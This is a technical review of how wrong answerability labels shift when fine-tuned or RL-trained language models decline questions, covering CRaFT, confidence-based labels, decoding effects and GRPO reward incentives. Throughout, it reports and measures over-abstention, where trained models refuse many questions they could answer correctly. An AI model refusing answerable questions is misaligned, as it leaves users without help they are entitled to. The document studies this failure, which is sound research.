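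When a grader's errors are correlated across answers to the same question, more easy questions can be wrongly labeled "decline". Suppose a model answers each question in a set ten times and is always right, and a question is labeled "decline" if the grader accepts fewer than half of its answers. If the grader rejects each answer independently with probability 0.2, fewer than 1% of the questions get that label. If it instead rejects every answer to one question in five, its false-negative rate is the same, but 20% of the questions get the label.

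Yang and colleagues also tried a version with no threshold, in which each of the ten answers becomes a training example. A question with six right answers and four wrong ones appears six times with an answer and four times with an apology. The mixture reflects p on average, so no single unlucky draw decides the label, although a grader's mistakes still shift the mixture. On TriviaQA, this version declined 67.7% of the questions LLaMA-2-13B could not answer before training, compared with 47.7% with the threshold. But it also declined more of the questions the model had answered correctly, 15.9% compared with 9.9%.

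### Lucky guesses

A low threshold reduces the harm from wrongly rejecting correct answers, because one accepted answer is enough to label a question answerable. But it also lets lucky guesses produce that label. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer to a question, the probability that at least one of ten attempts is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. A rule that requires only one right answer would therefore give the question a false-answerable label 40% of the time, while a rule that requires all ten to be right would almost never do so.

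Multiple-choice questions make lucky correct answers much more common. Zhang and colleagues used MMLU, a test with four options per question in subjects from law to mathematics, and took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would get a quarter of such questions right on average. Before training, LLaMA-7B scored 26.8% on the MMLU subjects used for training, and LLaMA-13B scored 41.4%.

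A simple calculation roughly estimates how many "answer" labels came from lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. For LLaMA-7B this gives k = 2.4%, so about nine in ten of its right answers were lucky. For LLaMA-13B, k is 22% and nearly half of the right answers were lucky. Under the same assumption, β is 25% for both models, because each guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it doesn't know. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so these figures are only illustrations.

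Such labels can teach a model to refuse nearly every question without making its remaining answers more reliable. OpenLLaMA-3B, the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues trained, started at 21.2% accuracy on these subjects, no better than chance. After training with refusals as targets, it answered only 5.8% of the questions and got 22.0% of those right.

Zhu and colleagues largely avoid the problem on multiple-choice questions by basing the label on the probability the model gives to the correct option. If the model guesses evenly among four options, that probability is 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.5 the question gets a "decline" label.

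### Labels that go out of date

Fine-tuning changes what a model can answer, but the labels still describe the model as it was before training. Zhu and colleagues attribute some of the over-abstention that follows fine-tuning to these outdated labels, and some to conflicts between similar questions. Their method, CRaFT, aims to remove both causes.

They cite results from Cheng and colleagues as evidence of the problem. After the model was trained on knowledge labels, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

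#### Static conflict

A static conflict occurs when two questions look alike to the model but have opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues represent each question by the model's hidden state in its last layer, and compare two questions by the cosine similarity of these states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The conflict rate is the share of "decline" questions that have a close neighbor among the "answer" questions:

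conflict rate = (1/|D|) Σᵢ 1[ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > s ]

Here D is the set of "decline" questions, i runs over D, j runs over the "answer" questions, r is a question's hidden state and s is a similarity cutoff. The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues found substantial conflict rates at a cutoff of 0.97.

Two labels can conflict even when both are correct. For example, a model may know the capital of Australia but not the capital of Burkina Faso, yet represent the two questions in much the same way. Training then pushes similar hidden states toward answering in one case and abstaining in the other, and the model may start to decline both questions.

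*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on what the model has learned about the subject from those that don't. After training on 1,000 examples of the first kind with refusals as targets, alongside 1,000 correctly answered questions, the model refused only 33% of new examples of that kind. So a model may learn little from even correct "decline" labels when its internal state resembles its state when it answers correctly.

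Zhu and colleagues reduce static conflict by also using the model's certainty, which depends only on the model's own output and not on the key. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is

Σ p(a) log p(a)

over the four options. This is 0 when one option has all the probability and −1.39 when all four are equal. For open questions, they sample ten answers and average the similarity between every pair. They argue that certainty changes smoothly with the hidden state whereas correctness can jump, so similar questions will have similar certainty. The argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the correct option also changes smoothly, and only the label jumps when that probability crosses the threshold.

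#### Dynamic conflict

A dynamic conflict occurs when training makes an initially correct label wrong. Suppose a model gives a question's correct option a probability of 0.4, so the question gets a "decline" label. Fine-tuning on other questions then raises the probability to 0.6, but the target is still "I don't know".

To find such questions, Zhu and colleagues run a rehearsal in which they fine-tune a copy of the model on 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and confidently, then remeasure its correctness on every question. On MMLU, LLaMA-3-8B's correctness was below 0.5 on 5,175 questions before the fine-tuning, and it rose on 3,571 (69%) of them.

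The 69% overstates how many labels went out of date. It includes any rise, even one from 0.20 to 0.21, and random drift alone would raise about half of the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many questions crossed the threshold. On TriviaQA, where they measure correctness from ten sampled answers, only 12% to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved, depending on the size of the rehearsal. Some of those improvements must also be due to chance, since ten new answers to the same question often give a different score.

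#### How CRaFT filters the labels

CRaFT uses both measurements to choose training examples:

1. Measure the model's correctness μ and certainty σ on every question.
2. Run the rehearsal and record the change in correctness, Δμ.
3. Put questions with μ at or above the threshold in the "answer" pool.
4. Put questions with μ below the threshold in the "decline" pool only if Δμ is negative. Discard the others, because the model may be learning them.
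5. Keep the most certain questions from the "answer" pool and the least certain from the "decline" pool.
6. Replace the answers in the "decline" group with "I don't know", and fine-tune the original model on the two groups.

To reduce conflict, step 5 of CRaFT also removes questions that the model answers wrongly but with high certainty, even though their "decline" labels are correct. These are the questions on which a user most needs a refusal.

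Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with labels based on correctness alone. These are their results for LLaMA-3-8B, as percentages of test questions:

| | MMLU: right | Wrong | Declined | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Told it may decline, no training | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| Fine-tuned without refusals | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
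| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

Their main measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, combines right and wrong answers. They define it by areas in a diagram, but it simplifies to

THS = C − W · (C₀ / W₀)

where C and W are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and C₀ and W₀ are those before training. LLaMA-3-8B was right about twice as often as it was wrong on MMLU, so each wrong answer cancels about two right ones. CRaFT scores 34.0 on MMLU and the correctness-only labels score 20.4. CRaFT also had the higher score in the other seven comparisons, which cover two models and four test sets.

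CRaFT was intended to reduce over-abstention, but it produced more refusals than the correctness-only labels in seven of the eight comparisons, and fewer right answers in the same seven. Its extra refusals were better targeted than random ones. On MMLU, it reduced right answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points. The model trained on correctness-only labels gave three right answers for every wrong one, so random extra refusals would have removed about three right answers for each wrong one.

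Zhu and colleagues removed one filter at a time, but their results do not show that each filter helps by itself. With certainty but no rehearsal, LLaMA-3-8B scored 12.8 on TriviaQA, below its 18.8 with correctness alone. With rehearsal but no certainty, it scored 6.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, below its 12.2 with correctness alone. LLaMA-2-7B scored higher on ARC-Challenge with either filter removed than with full CRaFT. Across four rehearsal sizes, LLaMA-3-8B's MMLU scores ranged from 27.7 to 34.0, all higher than with correctness alone, and the main results use the size with the highest score.

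*GRAIT* (2025) likewise selects a subset of the training examples to limit over-abstention, but uses gradients to choose them.

#### Why lost accuracy is not all label error

The table above suggests several other reasons for lost accuracy. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on TriviaQA data with no "I don't know" answers cut its right answers from 66.8% to 55.0%. Wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%, so this training damaged the model's ability to answer as well as making it decline a few questions. An instruction that allowed the model to decline, without any training, reduced right answers by a similar amount, to 53.9%.

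The mix of examples may also matter. In both CRaFT and the correctness-only runs, four out of five training examples were refusals. A model might learn from this to decline often even if every label were correct.

Some of the loss in Cheng and colleagues' results is deliberate. Their default rule labels a question "decline" if the model misses it once in ten attempts, so a model that learned the rule perfectly would decline many questions that it usually gets right. The drop from 45.05% to 28.57% therefore reflects label errors, the strict threshold and the side effects of fine-tuning, and the two totals don't show how much each contributed.

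### Labels from the model's confidence

If graders are unreliable, a model's confidence in its answer can set the label instead, with no answer key. Zhang and colleagues tested an early version of this. They sampled ten answers per question and labeled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". They then checked how well the trained model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. Confidence labels gave a better ranking than correctness labels in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU.

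However, a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, sampled 20 answers to each of about 560,000 questions. Agreement tracked correctness closely but was generally too high, so the models were overconfident. The researchers trained models to predict this agreement, then corrected the predictions with labels from an answer key. With 1,000 of these labels, they reached about 98% of the performance they got with all 560,000. They trained the models to report a confidence score rather than to decline, so the result may not fully apply to abstention.

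Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, compared the two kinds of label directly for abstention. They took six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 700 training questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. Their confidence measure was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer:

s = (1/m) Σ log P(tᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

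where m is the number of tokens. For the questions with the lowest s, the training target was "I'm not sure". For the others, it was the model's own answer, right or wrong. The comparison models learned to decline the questions that they had answered wrongly according to the key. Asaria and colleagues adjusted the confidence threshold so that both versions answered roughly the same share of questions, and had a separate model judge the answers.

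Training with confidence labels and training with correctness labels produced no detectable difference in error rate on any of the six models. For Llama-3.1-8B, 16.4% of the answers were wrong with confidence labels and 14.9% with correctness labels, compared with 44.5% before training. The other five models had slightly lower error rates with confidence labels.

This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because Asaria and colleagues trained each model only once and the trained models answered few of the 700 test questions. Qwen3-1.7B with confidence labels answered about 56 (8%), so its 28.6% error rate has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. The confidence versions also tended to answer slightly fewer questions, which would lower their error rates if the extra questions they declined were hard.

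Training on either confidence labels or correctness labels led to heavy over-abstention. Qwen3-4B was right on about 34% of the questions before training but answered only 9% after training on confidence labels, so it must have declined nearly three-quarters of the questions it had been able to answer. Asaria and colleagues report that the models trained on correctness labels also over-abstained.

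A grader that rejects correct answers cannot affect confidence labels, but these labels mark confident mistakes as answerable. Asaria and colleagues found that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold, but they do not name the model or the threshold. The threshold was presumably looser than the one used in the comparison, where the confidence-trained models gave wrong answers to at most about 7% of all questions. The training target for a confident mistake is the model's own wrong answer, so the false-answerable label trains the model to repeat it. A correctness label would mark the same question "decline" if the grader marked the answer wrong.

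## How wrong labels move the point at which a fine-tuned model abstains

Fine-tuning on answerability labels teaches a model how often questions similar to a given one are labeled "decline". If some labels are wrong, the model learns the wrong frequency, and a short derivation gives the size of the error.

### The learned probability

Let u(x) be the probability that question x is truly unanswerable, given everything the model can make out about it. For a plainly answerable question, u is 0. If the model can't tell the questions in some group apart and 40% of them are unanswerable, u is 0.4 for each. (With knowledge labels, read "unanswerable" as "one this model should decline".)

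Under class-conditional noise, a question can get a "decline" label in two ways. It may be unanswerable and correctly labeled, with probability (1 − β)u, or answerable and wrongly labeled, with probability α(1 − u). Together these give

q(x) = (1 − β)u(x) + α(1 − u(x)) = α + (1 − α − β)u(x)

Cross-entropy training pushes the model towards q. If the model declines with probability p, the part of its average loss that depends on the choice between refusing and answering is

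−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. With enough data and capacity, the model therefore learns to decline with probability q(x), although the developer wanted u(x).

Now suppose that the model abstains whenever its learned probability exceeds a threshold t. Solving q(x) > t for u(x) gives

u(x) > (t − α) / (1 − α − β)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the model in effect applies to the true probability.

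| α | β | Intended threshold t | Effective threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | over-abstention |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | under-abstention |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no shift |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.167 | over-abstention |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.833 | under-abstention |

In the first row, a question with a 40% chance of being unanswerable has a learned probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The model therefore declines it, although an answer probably exists.

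Label noise leaves the threshold t unchanged only if t = α/(α + β), which is one half when the error rates are equal. Noise lowers the threshold if t is below that value and raises it if t is above. With equal error rates, a developer who sets t at 0.7 to avoid needless refusals will therefore get a model that abstains even less often than intended. A model with t below α declines every question, and one with t above 1 − β declines none.

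The damage also depends on how many questions fall between the intended and effective thresholds. In the first row, the model's decision changes only for questions with u between 0.375 and 0.5. If the model can nearly always tell whether a question has an answer, few questions will fall in that range.

### From an audit figure to α

To get α from an audit of "decline" labels, let s be the share of the dataset labeled "decline" and e the share of those items that are answerable. If every "answer" label is correct, then

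α = se / (se + 1 − s)

The audit of SUM puts e at 13% at most (13.07% before rounding), which gives these values for different mixes:

| Share labeled "decline" | α | Effective threshold when t = 0.5 and β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.49 |
| 25% | 4.2% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 11.6% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 34.3% | 0.24 |

The last row is plausible because four out of five training examples in the main CRaFT experiments were refusals, but nobody has measured e for those labels.

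Unnoticed errors among the "answer" labels can reverse the direction of the shift. In the 10% mix, faults in 1% of the unedited problems would raise the threshold to 0.54, and faults in 5% to about 0.75. An auditor who checked only the "decline" labels would predict slight over-abstention, even though training on the dataset would make the model answer too often.

### Why the ranking of questions survives

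As long as α + β is less than 1, q(x) rises whenever u(x) rises. The learned probabilities are too high or too low, but the questions are still ranked in the right order. In the example with α = 0.2 and β = 0, raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 restores the intended behavior exactly.

*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (Pfahler, Bunse and Morik, 2021) summarizes the theory behind this result and applies it to picking out gamma rays in telescope data. Class-conditional noise leaves the best ranking unchanged, so the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. That requires either precise knowledge of both error rates or a small set of clean labels. Loss corrections can make the same adjustment during training.

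Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why random flips preserve the expected order of classifiers from best to worst. If every label flips with probability η, a classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. With 20% flips, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels, so the better one still looks better. Equal rates therefore do no harm at a threshold of one half. When the rates differ, the order can reverse. With α = 0.2 and β = 0, answering questions with u = 0.4 is right 60% of the time but matches only 48% of the labels, so abstaining looks better.

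These results assume plenty of data. Noise compresses the learned probabilities into the range from α to 1 − β, which makes questions harder to tell apart. When α and β are both 0.2, groups of questions with u at 0.4 and 0.6 have q at 0.44 and 0.56. A learner then needs nearly three times as many examples to separate the groups with the same confidence as it would without noise.

Accuracy does fall in practice, even where the theory predicts no loss. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers an experiment with Yelp reviews, in which the researchers flipped different shares of the positive and negative labels before fine-tuning three models:

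| Accuracy (%) | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With unlimited data, none of these flip rates should matter, because the correct label is still more common. The losses are small at 20% but large at 40%. Llama-2-7B's best result came with 30% of the labels flipped, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Sentiment is also easier to judge than answerability, so these figures are only a rough guide to abstention.

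### When the errors depend on the question

If α varies from question to question, the ranking of questions by risk can change too. For example, a grader might often reject correct fractional answers. A history question has u = 0.3 and no risk of a wrong "decline" label, so q is 0.3. A geometry question with a fractional answer has u = 0.1, but 40% of answerable questions like it get a wrong "decline" label, so q is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. The model now rates the geometry question as riskier. Any single threshold that makes it answer the geometry question also makes it answer the history question.

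*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work that found a similar contrast. BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial label noise but did much worse with realistic noise that depended on the input.

Label noise that depends on the question does not always change how the model ranks questions. R-Tuning tries each question only once, so its errors cluster among questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. With a perfect grader, though, the fine-tuned model learns to decline each question with probability one minus the original model's success rate, which still ranks the questions correctly. The ranking goes wrong when errors depend on some other feature of the question, such as the format of its answer.

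An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that label noise near the boundary between questions a model can and can't answer is a main cause of both needless refusals and made-up answers. They trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether it would answer correctly. Near the classifier's dividing line, questions the model got right and questions it got wrong overlapped heavily. They then used the classifier to label the questions and fine-tuned only on the quarter farthest from the line.

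Their combined score is the harmonic mean of an F1 score for answering and one for abstaining. On TriviaQA, it rose from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 for Llama-3-8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. With the classifier's labels but no filter, the scores were 75.7 and 73.3, so the filter added 1.4 and 4.3 points.

The gains are real but don't show that the discarded labels were wrong. A question that the model gets right half the time belongs near the dividing line even if its label is correct, and the filter removes such questions along with the mislabeled ones.

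### Sampling and greedy decoding

How a fine-tuned model chooses its words determines whether the effects of label noise are visible in its answers. Under plain sampling, it picks each word at random according to its learned probabilities, so it declines a plainly answerable question with probability α. If α is 0.2, it refuses one in five such questions, and may well answer a refused question on a second try.

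Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. If there is one possible answer and one possible refusal, with different first words, the model refuses only when q exceeds one half. An α of 0.2 then has no visible effect on clear questions. Sampling at a lower temperature favors probable words more strongly, so its effect falls between those of ordinary sampling and greedy decoding. The table gives the share of clear questions that the model refuses, where "local" noise is the α for the kind of question being asked.

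| Local α | Sampling, temperature 1 | Sampling, temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Once local noise passes one half, greedy decoding causes more wrong refusals than sampling. Suppose that 5% of a dataset's answerable questions have fractional answers, and that 60% of those have a wrong "decline" label while the rest of the data is clean. The average α is then 3%. A model that samples refuses 3% of answerable questions, whereas a greedy one refuses the full 5% that have fractional answers.

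Greedy decoding can also hide less than the table suggests. "I don't know" always starts with the same word, but the possible answers to a question may start with many different ones. If m is the probability of the most likely first word when the model does answer, greedy decoding refuses when q > (1 − q)m, which amounts to a threshold of

t = m / (1 + m)

This threshold is 0.5 when the model would always begin its answer the same way, 0.33 when m is 0.5, and 0.2 when m is 0.25. At that last value, an α of 0.2 with β at zero lowers the effective threshold to zero, and the model is on the verge of refusing even questions that certainly have an answer. Equal rates also no longer cancel out. With m at 0.5 and both rates at 0.2, the threshold drops from 0.33 to 0.22. Noise would then cause the most refusals on questions where the model's probability is split among several answers.

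All of this follows from the formula. Nobody appears to have tested it by comparing decoding methods on models trained with wrong answerability labels.

### What happens when the training responses change

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that flips answerability labels at chosen rates before supervised fine-tuning. The closest controlled evidence is in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, where Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a small part of a general fine-tuning set of 64,000 examples and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

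To choose which examples to alter, they collected 300 questions that a model should decline, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question rests on a false premise. They then gave every training example z an influence score:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f is the average log-probability of an abstaining response to the 300 questions, L(z) is the training loss on example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight in training would make the model abstain more. The researchers selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each group being 2.5% of the data. For comparison, they drew random groups of the same size.

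They tried four changes on each group: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, replacing the responses with refusals, and replacing them with replies that agree to help. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the training data. They tested the models on 1,800 prompts from AbstentionBench. The table shows abstention recall, in percent, after they replaced responses with refusals:

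| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Lowest scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with ones that agreed to help lowered recall in all four models. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. The effect of replacing responses generally grew as the number of examples rose from 800 to 3,200, while the effects of deleting examples or doubling their weight followed no clear pattern.

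Luo, Wang and colleagues show the effects of deletion and weighting on abstention only as curves, but they report numbers for a parallel experiment on refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, OLMo2-7B scored 0.79 with no examples changed. Rewriting the examples with the highest scores moved this to 0.88 or 0.33, depending on the direction of the rewrite, whereas deleting them or doubling their weight gave 0.78.

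For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the examples with the lowest scores raised recall by 16 points, but precision fell from 77% to 68% and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. The reported recall, precision and accuracy imply that over-abstention rose from roughly 11–15% to 25–30% in each model's highest-recall version. The researchers call the over-refusal penalty minor, but the overall change looks much like the effect of applying a lower threshold for abstaining to the same ranking.

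A rewritten response acts like a false-unanswerable label only if the instruction should have been answered, and many of the selected instructions should not have been. One asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them at length, so replacing it with a refusal may well have been a correction. The random groups imitate label noise better, with α around 2.5% if most instructions were answerable. In these groups, recall rose by 0 to 5 points and over-abstention by an estimated 1 to 6 points.

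Rewriting 1,600 random examples raised Gemma3-4B's recall by 5 points, while rewriting the 1,600 with the highest scores raised it by 21. This difference also supports the view that we can infer little from the error rate alone. Deletion had a weak effect, but these examples were not chosen for being wrong, so the result does not show that removing wrong labels is useless.

Training on very little data can change when a model abstains. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained reasoning models without labels on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but omits the initial rate. They instructed a frozen copy of the model to abstain if the question was unanswerable, then trained the model, which did not see the instruction, to match the copy's word probabilities.

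After ten updates, Qwen3-4B declined or otherwise handled 86.1% of unanswerable test questions correctly, up from 47.0%. Its over-abstention rose from zero to 3.2%. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the answerable version instead, the gain disappeared.

Li and Gu argue that the model could already detect missing information and that training only changed whether it acted on what it detected. If they are right, a few hundred consistent wrong labels could also move the point of abstention a long way. The shift could also be faster than the formula suggests, because the formula describes a model that has fully adapted to its data. However, Li and Gu did not test wrong labels.

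### Over-abstention with correct labels

A model can decline too often even when every label is correct, for example because unanswerable questions are more common in training than in use. If half of the training questions are unanswerable but only a tenth of users' questions are, the odds that a question is unanswerable are nine times lower in use than in training. A question that seemed 50% likely to be unanswerable in training has only a 10% chance in use, but the model still treats it as 50% likely. This moves the threshold further than a 20% error rate does in the first table.

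A change of subject can have the same effect. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that edits the hidden states of a frozen model. Each training question had two answer options and a third output for "cannot answer". They trained one version on MuSiQue and another on αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. They made αNLI questions unanswerable by replacing both observations with unrelated text. They then tested each version on data it had not seen, including HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the more likely continuation of a text.

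| Model and training data | Test data | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MuSiQue | αNLI | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MuSiQue | HellaSwag | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue | αNLI | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue | HellaSwag | 27% |

The 1.5B version trained on αNLI failed in the opposite way, abstaining on only 8% of the unanswerable HellaSwag questions. Luo, He and colleagues write that both failures "vanish" at 7B, but declining more than a quarter of answerable questions is still a serious fault.

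They added no label errors, but MuSiQue's 50-question check found five existing ones. Even if all five were on questions marked unanswerable, and about half of the 50 were marked that way, α in a balanced training set would be about 17%, which would lower a threshold of 0.5 to 0.40. That shift is too small to plausibly explain why a model declines 91% of answerable questions.

Much of the 7B model's problem was again its threshold. The model's learned probability of "cannot answer" still ranked the unfamiliar questions well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. Resetting the threshold without any labels raised accuracy from 68% to 74% on HellaSwag and from 73% to 81% on αNLI. Training on a mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue, without increasing the total amount of data, cut over-abstention to 10% on HellaSwag and 5% on αNLI.

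Published models fine-tuned to abstain behave similarly. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents, includes two versions of a model called Trust-Align. Fine-tuning raised their correct abstention from 36% and 57% to about 90%, but the fine-tuned models attempted only 43–44% of answerable questions. Other systems in the benchmark achieved nearly as much correct abstention while attempting 79%. Fine-tuning moved the models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining but didn't improve it. Without an audit of their training labels, we can't tell how much of this came from label errors.

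Resetting the threshold fails when the ranking itself is worse, which can also happen with correct labels. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on a model's hidden states, using the same questions and labels. They deleted the passage from every unanswerable example for one classifier and kept it for the other, then calibrated both on the same labeled data.

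On SQuAD 2.0, the classifier trained without these passages had an AUROC of 0.923 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.947 for the classifier trained with them. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.904 and 0.934. When used to filter the models' answers, the classifiers trained without the passages withheld more correct answers but let through fewer answers to unanswerable questions.

In other cases the ranking hardly transfers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested hidden-state classifiers trained on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions mostly ask about things nobody knows. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.995 within SelfAware, but between 0.46 and 0.57 on SUM's edited mathematics problems. Those scores are close to chance, so no threshold would have made the classifiers useful there.

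## How wrong labels become wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label changes only which of the model's own responses earn a reward, so its effect depends on what the model writes.

Shi and colleagues trained models on SUM, their set of edited mathematics problems. The reward is 1 for correctly answering a question marked "answer" or for responding "I don't know" to one marked "decline", and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" must be the only text in the final-answer box, so a response can't be rewarded for refusing if it also gives an answer there.

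### When a wrong label has an effect

Suppose an answerable problem is wrongly labeled "decline", and the model writes eight responses to it under GRPO. If none of them refuses, the model learns nothing from the problem, even if all eight answers are right. If exactly one refuses, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. In a group of G responses, a lone rewarded response gets an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 7.9 when G is 64.

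A model that refuses with probability r produces at least one refusal in a group with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᴳ:

| Refusal rate | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% |

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for wrong answer keys in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They call a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces the response that the key rewards, and inactive if the model never does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong keys. For inactive keys, they used strings the model was unlikely to write. The active keys were wrong answers taken from the model's current responses. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks.

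| Wrong keys | Average after training, inactive | Average after training, active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Inactive keys mostly waste training problems. Active keys were clearly worse than inactive ones at 10% and at 90%, where the model ended below its starting point, but hardly worse at 50%.

A label that wrongly marks a problem as unanswerable can have no effect at first and begin to affect training later. A wrong answer key of 37 has no effect as long as the model never answers 37. But all "decline" labels reward the same phrase, and Shi and colleagues add an instruction containing that phrase to every question. As training on correctly labeled unanswerable problems makes refusals more common, more groups of responses to mislabeled problems will contain a refusal, which the wrong label then rewards.

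One of their models seems to have stayed in the inactive phase. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused only 1% of SUM's test problems after training with 10% edited problems. With 30%, its average refusal rate on unanswerable questions reached about 90%. A likely reason is that it rarely tried refusing in the run with 10%. (Shi and colleagues used PPO, which compares each response with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group, but PPO can't reward a refusal that the model never writes either.)

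### Which questions a model does best to decline

Once refusals are common, the reward itself determines which questions the model should decline. Let c be the probability that the model's attempt at an answerable question is right, and suppose that the model can't tell which answerable questions have wrong labels. An attempt then earns (1 − α)c on average, because the label is "answer" with probability 1 − α. A refusal earns α. Refusing pays better when

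c < α / (1 − α)

This is a derivation from the reward, and nobody has measured the threshold in a trained model. With the 13% of faulty edits from SUM's audit, it gives these values:

| Share of training problems edited | α | Answerable questions worth declining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | those the model gets right less than 1.5% of the time |
| 30% | 5.3% | less than 5.6% of the time |
| 50% | 11.6% | less than 13% of the time |

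The model therefore loses hard questions first. It should still attempt a question that it always gets right unless α exceeds one half.

Fine-tuning spreads the damage differently. With α at 20%, a fine-tuned model that samples its answers refuses about a fifth of all clearly answerable questions, easy or hard. The policy that earns the most under SUM's reward refuses every question it gets right less than 25% of the time and none of the others. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation can move this point while refusals are still rare, especially in large groups, where a lone refusal has a very large advantage.)

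The same comparison applies when every label is correct. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model can't tell whether it lacks a necessary fact, and one in ten such problems is marked "decline". Declining earns 0.1 on average and attempting earns 0.9c, so declining is better when c is below 11%. At SUM's error rate, wrong labels would account for only 1.3 percentage points of the 10% marked "decline". Most of the incentive to decline hard problems would therefore come from correct labels and the model's uncertainty.

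False-answerable labels have less influence under this reward than in fine-tuning. An unanswerable question marked "answer" comes with a key, and an attempt is rewarded only if it matches that key. Suppose a share β of recognizably unanswerable questions is marked "answer" and an attempt matches the key with probability g. Attempting such a question then earns βg on average, and refusing earns 1 − β. Refusing is better whenever β is below one half, whatever g is. Faults in 1% or 5% of SUM's source problems would put β at about 9% or 34%, so refusing would remain the best response to these questions. On questions whose answerability is unclear to the model, false-answerable labels would still reduce the reward for refusing.

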